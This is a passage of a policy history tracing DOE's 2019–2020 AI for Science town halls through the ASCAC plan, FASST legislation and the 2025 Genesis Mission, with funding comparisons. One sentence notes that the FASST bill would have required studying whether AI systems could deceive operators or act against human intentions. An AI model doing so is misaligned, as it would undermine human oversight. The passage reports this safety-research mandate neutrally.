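The introduction ends by suggesting that DOE work with industry on at least two roadmaps. One, "Instrument-to-Edge," would develop shared tools for designing, steering and safely operating instruments, so that each facility did not have to write its own. The other would continue DOE's line of leading supercomputers and adapt them to AI. Perlmutter at Berkeley, Aurora at Argonne and Frontier at Oak Ridge would come first, followed by upgrades based on what the new software needed.

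The supercomputer roadmap was close to what the laboratories already did. Instrument-to-Edge was more novel and probably harder to organize, because facilities with different equipment and sponsors would have to agree on common software. For both, the introduction recommends methods DOE had used before, such as having scientists and hardware designers work together from the start.

According to its introduction, the report is not "a detailed implementation plan." It gives no budget, schedule or order of priority for either roadmap, whereas the 2007 report had at least estimated the price of a machine and of the research behind it. The ambition had not shrunk, though, as Womble still listed groundwork for a program "at the scale of ECP" among the aims of the town halls. Anyone preparing a budget request for such a program would have had to work out the costs from scratch.

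### The ten-year forecasts in 2026

Stevens forecast that trained models would replace data, that software would work semi-autonomously, and that AI would contribute to theory. These forecasts still have until 2029 to come true.

The data chapter helps to explain the prediction about data. Scientists cannot search through exabytes whenever they have a question, so they need something compact that captures the same information, as Kepler's laws did for decades of planetary observations. So far, trained models have done more to replace simulations than to replace data. Weather forecasting has come closest to fulfilling the prediction. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a model trained on decades of past weather as part of its regular service, but the model still needs current observations to start each forecast, and the center kept its physics-based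 model as well.

Software can now do a large part of some research projects. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, described a system called Robin that read the literature on a common cause of blindness, proposed an existing drug as a treatment, and analyzed the results of laboratory experiments carried out by people. This fits the word "semi-autonomously," though robots have a much larger role in the report. A single drug candidate does not show that the method works for many questions.

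The forecast about theory has proved the most accurate, at least in mathematics. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply certain small matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. AI systems have since proved long-open conjectures. Progress has been much faster than it was with Argonne's old theorem-proving programs.

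### What the report missed about language models

The report came out less than three years before ChatGPT, and parts of it nearly describe what language models now do. The computer science chapter predicted that programmers would describe what they wanted in ordinary language and software would write the code. It suggested that with such tools, a newcomer to supercomputing could finish a task in a tenth of the time an expert needed, with a program that ran ten times faster than the expert's. Chapter 10 mentions programs that extract information from scientific papers and others that were beginning to pass eighth-grade science exams.

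The organizers also knew that companies could produce important scientific AI. At the Washington meeting, Nichols, Stevens and Yelick named DeepMind in *AI for Science Grand Challenges* as one of the groups that could already predict a protein's structure from its sequence. The challenge the three set for the next decade was to predict what the protein does.

The report's chapters on computer science, foundations and software do not forecast a general-purpose model, built by a company, that chemists, programmers and mathematicians would all use. Chapter 10 instead treats the "domain-agnostic" character of machine learning as a weakness and proposes building knowledge of each field into the models. Companies took a different approach and trained very large models on text from nearly every field, and those models learned a good deal of that knowledge without having it built in.

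Few people expected this development in early 2020, so the report's failure to predict it is mostly excusable. The development did weaken one of the report's assumptions, that companies would supply chips and basic software while DOE's scientists built most of the models for science. The case for DOE's instruments and experimental data held up better, because a model trained on text cannot measure a new material.

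## From the report to a department-wide AI program, 2020 to 2026

The proposal moved quickly at first. The director of the Office of Science had asked ASCAC what AI could do for the office's research and how ASCR should respond. An ASCAC subcommittee on AI first met in February 2020, the month the town hall report came out, and heard from the organizers. The AI plan took seven months to get from its first town hall to a formal ASCAC review, compared with about three years for the exascale plan.

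### The advisory committee's ten-year plan

Tony Hey of Britain's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory chaired the 14-member subcommittee. The other members were the chief scientist of DOE's new AI office, supercomputing researcher Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee, six other university researchers, and one representative from the advisory committee of each of the other five Office of Science programs. The membership list includes nobody from Argonne, Oak Ridge or Berkeley, so the subcommittee was more independent than the group that wrote the town hall report. But it heard from few skeptics. The speakers included people from Google, Microsoft and other technology companies, the chipmakers Intel and Cerebras, and Oak Ridge's own AI program, and several of their employers stood to gain from a new initiative.

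The subcommittee finished its work in September 2020. The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Final Draft of Report to the Committee* (2020) mainly recommended a ten-year AI for Science initiative, funded on the same scale as the exascale program. Like the town hall report, it did not include a budget. The Exascale Computing Project alone cost about $1.8 billion, so with supercomputers included, the recommendation implied a request for billions of dollars.

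The initiative would have four themes: applications of AI in each science, algorithms and their mathematical foundations, software, and new hardware. The subcommittee wanted all four to advance together, as they had in ECP. The work would start with an "incubation" phase of research projects, linked by centers where scientists, programmers and hardware designers would cooperate. This phase would determine which grand challenges to pursue and which tools they required. Larger development projects would follow, and then deployment at DOE's facilities. Research would continue throughout, because the later work was bound to raise new questions. The town hall report had collected dozens of challenges without ranking them, and the plan sensibly let DOE choose among them after seeing some results.

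The subcommittee also had to explain why DOE couldn't just buy AI from technology companies. Several of its reasons had come up at the town halls: scientists often have little data, their models have to obey physical laws, and mistakes can have serious consequences. It added that scientific data is expensive to collect and rarely has the labels that many commercial methods need, and that industry has nothing like DOE's user facilities. Most of these reasons have held up, but the argument about small datasets is weaker now because general-purpose models can be useful in fields where a laboratory has little data of its own.

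Much of the subcommittee's material came from the town halls. The subcommittee reused their grand challenges for fusion and nuclear physics, made Instrument-to-Edge a separate recommendation, and repeated the line about machine learning being mostly an art. But the laboratories were not alone in calling for an AI for Science initiative in 2020. The subcommittee also credited a recent report by PCAST, the president's council of science advisers, with recommending one.

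### What Congress authorized, and what it funded

Within months, Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act, which did not follow the subcommittee's plan. It became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense bill. Its DOE provisions, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, require the department to run an AI research program across all its relevant offices. Like the town hall chapters, the list of research topics covers simulation, mathematical foundations, automated control, hardware and standardized datasets. It also includes trustworthy AI, meaning research on explaining models, reducing their bias and establishing that they are safe. DOE must make its laboratories' supercomputers available to the program and upgrade them for AI.

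The act authorized $200 million for the program in fiscal 2021, rising to $262 million in 2025, for a total of about $1.15 billion over five years. That averages $230 million a year, close to what ECP received, but the money also had to cover computer upgrades, which DOE had paid for separately in the exascale program. The same act authorized about $4.8 billion for AI at the National Science Foundation, more than four times as much.

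An authorization only permits spending, and actual funding for AI at DOE started much lower. In fiscal 2020 the Office of Science had $71 million for AI. For 2021 the White House requested $125 million, with contributions from all six of the office's research programs, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The Department of Energy's *FY 2021 SC Congressional Overview* justified prioritizing AI as a way to continue progress "during and after" the exascale initiative, an argument the town hall organizers also made.

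AIP reported that the House supported the full $125 million. *Final FY21 Appropriations* (Peterson, 2021) reports that the final law gave AI a substantial increase, although the Office of Science's total budget grew by only $26 million, to $7 billion. This was progress for AI research, but not a program on the scale of exascale computing, for which the White House had requested $475 million that year, almost four times its request for AI.

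### A second round of workshops, and FASST

No initiative on the recommended scale followed, and in 2022 the laboratories held another series of workshops. This time the Office of Science shared sponsorship with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia joined the three original hosts in leading the workshops. More than 1,000 people took part, about as many as in 2019, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI*.

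The resulting report, *AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, came out in 2023, and Argonne posted it at the same web address as the town hall report. It again described grand challenges, such as better climate models and new reactor designs. Adding national security gave the proposal a second sponsor inside DOE and probably made it easier to win support in Congress.

On July 16, 2024, DOE presented its plan for Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). The department and its 17 laboratories pledged to "build the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" (Dabbs, 2024, *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*). They needed Congress to fund the program.

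Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced a bill to do so six days earlier. The *Department of Energy AI Act* would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total, more than six times ECP's budget. The bill called for at least eight research centers, all at national laboratories, with at least $30 million a year each. It divided the program into training data, computing platforms, AI models and applications.

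The FASST bill also covered dangers that the town hall report had neglected. It would have required DOE to study whether AI systems could deceive their operators, act autonomously against human intentions, or help people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The version that the Senate energy committee approved in November, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), no longer specified an amount of funding for FASST. A House bill would have provided $300 million a year, an eighth of the Senate's original figure, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. AIP's page tracking the Senate bill, *Department of Energy AI Act*, lists no action after the committee vote. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

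Senate appropriators had meanwhile offered something smaller in their fiscal 2025 spending bill, which included a new $100 million line for AI and at least $160 million for AI across the Office of Science, according to the Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024). The full Senate never took up the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025*. Congress instead passed a stopgap law in March 2025 that mostly continued the previous year's funding. Four and a half years after ASCAC's recommendation, DOE still had no AI program comparable to its exascale program.

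### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created a department-wide AI program, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. The order directed DOE to build a platform that uses AI and high-performance computing to speed up scientific discovery, and the administration compared the effort to the Manhattan Project (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The program aims to double scientific productivity within a decade.

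The platform would combine datasets, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories, and connect them through a new system, the American Science Cloud, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Congress had already ordered some of the preparation. A note added to the U.S. Code's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Research Program* directs DOE to have its laboratories work with companies to clean and organize its scientific data for AI.

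The laboratories got most of the early money. In December 2025 DOE announced $320 million in awards, including $30 million to Argonne (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). These awards were mainly for building the platform. DOE also held a competition for teams to work on specific scientific challenges. In July 2026 it selected nearly 300 projects from applications across all 50 states (Department of Energy, 2026, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*). Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, gave the number as 278.

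DOE committed more than $250 million of its own budget to the research awards, AIP reported, which averages a little under $1 million per project. In 2019 the organizers had asked whether science needed a few large efforts or many small teams, and Genesis has some of both.

### Who is paying for it

The mission's largest funding figures are pledges of more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies and another $2.5 billion from companies. NASA (2026) joined in July. According to AIP, the Defense Department expected to commit more than $200 million from its fiscal 2026 budget and more than $1.3 billion from later budgets. If the $5 billion includes those sums, about a quarter of it comes from those later budgets.

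The companies' contributions consist of computing, access to models, and tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for using their models. Google, for example, promised $40 million in tokens and cloud credits. These could be very useful to scientists who would otherwise have to buy them. But a company can value its credits at the price it charges customers, which may be well above what they cost to provide. Laboratories also can't use the credits to pay staff.

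The White House requested $1.2 billion for DOE's new AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November 2026 the Senate appropriations committee released a draft that capped funding for Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million. By late that month Congress had not passed a final bill, and DOE was operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law due to expire on December 11. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding."

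That shortage has led to a dispute over funding for the rest of DOE's research. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, news reports have alleged that Gil's office is diverting research funds to Genesis, and Gil rejected the allegation in a November interview.

The critics have a reasonable case, given where the money came from. IFP found that most of the $320 million in first awards and the competition for challenge teams, then worth $294 million, came from DOE's regular appropriations, including efforts the Office of Science already funded, or from money that laboratories normally set aside for research of their own choosing. When a new project uses existing money, DOE has to give up something else it could have funded. However, some of the funding may have gone to AI projects that would have continued anyway, and renaming them takes nothing from other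 scientists.

The timing has made this worse. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that on the day of the July announcements, the White House's senior science adviser said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. Scientists would probably object less to Genesis if their own budgets were growing.

### How Genesis compares with the 2020 proposal

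Because ASCAC's 2020 proposal was for a DOE program, it is fairer to compare it with DOE's own funding for Genesis than with the much larger $7.5 billion pledged in Genesis's first year. The Senate's draft figure of $467.8 million is almost the same as the $475 million that the White House requested for exascale computing in fiscal 2021. If it becomes law, DOE will have roughly the annual funding that ASCAC wanted, before adjusting for inflation, but about six years later.

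ASCAC wanted the Office of Science to run the initiative, with a central role for ASCR and the laboratories, but Genesis came from the White House, and Gil runs it from a level above the Office of Science. DOE's reorganization in November 2025 put Gil in charge of that office and four others, including the AI and quantum office, according to McKenzie (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*. The White House wanted the $1.2 billion for Genesis to go to the AI and quantum office, not to ASCR, which the town hall organizers had hoped would lead.

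Genesis also relies much more on companies. In 2020 the subcommittee invited them to help design hardware and software, but argued that DOE could not depend only on outside AI research and had to build its own programs. The Genesis consortium, through which companies and other organizations contribute, grew from about 40 members in July 2026 to about 70 in November, and some of them supply models. Relying on companies is mostly a sensible response to how good commercial models have become, but it leaves DOE's scientists more exposed if a company raises its prices, withdraws a model or restricts its use.

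The technical plans have more in common. Supercomputers, automated laboratories and better scientific data were all in the town hall report. The data problem has proved as hard to solve as the report warned. In November 2026 Gil said that making existing datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort." Quantum computing has a much larger place in Genesis. ASCAC's theme of algorithms and foundations, which covered research on when people can trust a model, has no equivalent among the platform components that IFP lists. DOE may well fund such research elsewhere, but the theme was one of four in the 2020 plan.

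### How much the town halls had to do with it

The best evidence for a causal link is a series of documents. ASCAC's subcommittee heard the organizers and borrowed from their report. Many of the same laboratories then ran the 2022 workshops, and both Senate versions of the FASST bill required DOE's strategic plan to be consistent with the report from those workshops. FASST never received its funding, but its central idea, a single AI program for the whole department built around the laboratories' computers and data, reappeared in Genesis. Some of the wording is also similar. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes an effort to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform," which is close to the FASST pledge of 2024.

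The links get weaker toward the end of the series. The FASST bill cites the laboratories' 2023 report and another from 2024, but not the one from the town halls. The overlap in people is also mostly among the laboratories. Gil was the director of IBM's research division in 2019 and joined PCAST that October. Gil could therefore have taken the idea of an AI for Science initiative from PCAST's own work rather than from the town halls.

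White House priorities offer another explanation. The administration had made AI a research priority before the first town hall. Its request to raise the Office of Science's AI funding to $125 million was published in the same month as the town hall report, so officials must have prepared most of the request earlier. Some of those officials had attended the town halls and may have been influenced by them, but they could not have been responding to the finished report. Genesis also suited the administration's wider aims in 2025, particularly competition with China. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) identifies that competition as part of how the administration presented the mission.

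The AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 probably had its largest effect on the program's size. Before the boom, the laboratories had a detailed case and ASCAC's support, but the White House requested only $125 million a year for AI across the Office of Science. In 2024, two senators proposed $2.4 billion a year, about 19 times as much. The scientific case had not strengthened nearly that much, but far more politicians had seen what AI could do. Their FASST bill also included many ideas from the boom, such as foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) and systems with more than a trillion parameters.

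The town halls probably influenced the design of DOE's AI program more than its size or timing. A president who wanted a large AI program for science in 2025 would have had good reason to choose DOE anyway, because it owned the supercomputers and the instruments. But the department could start quickly partly because its laboratories had spent six years deciding how they would use the money.
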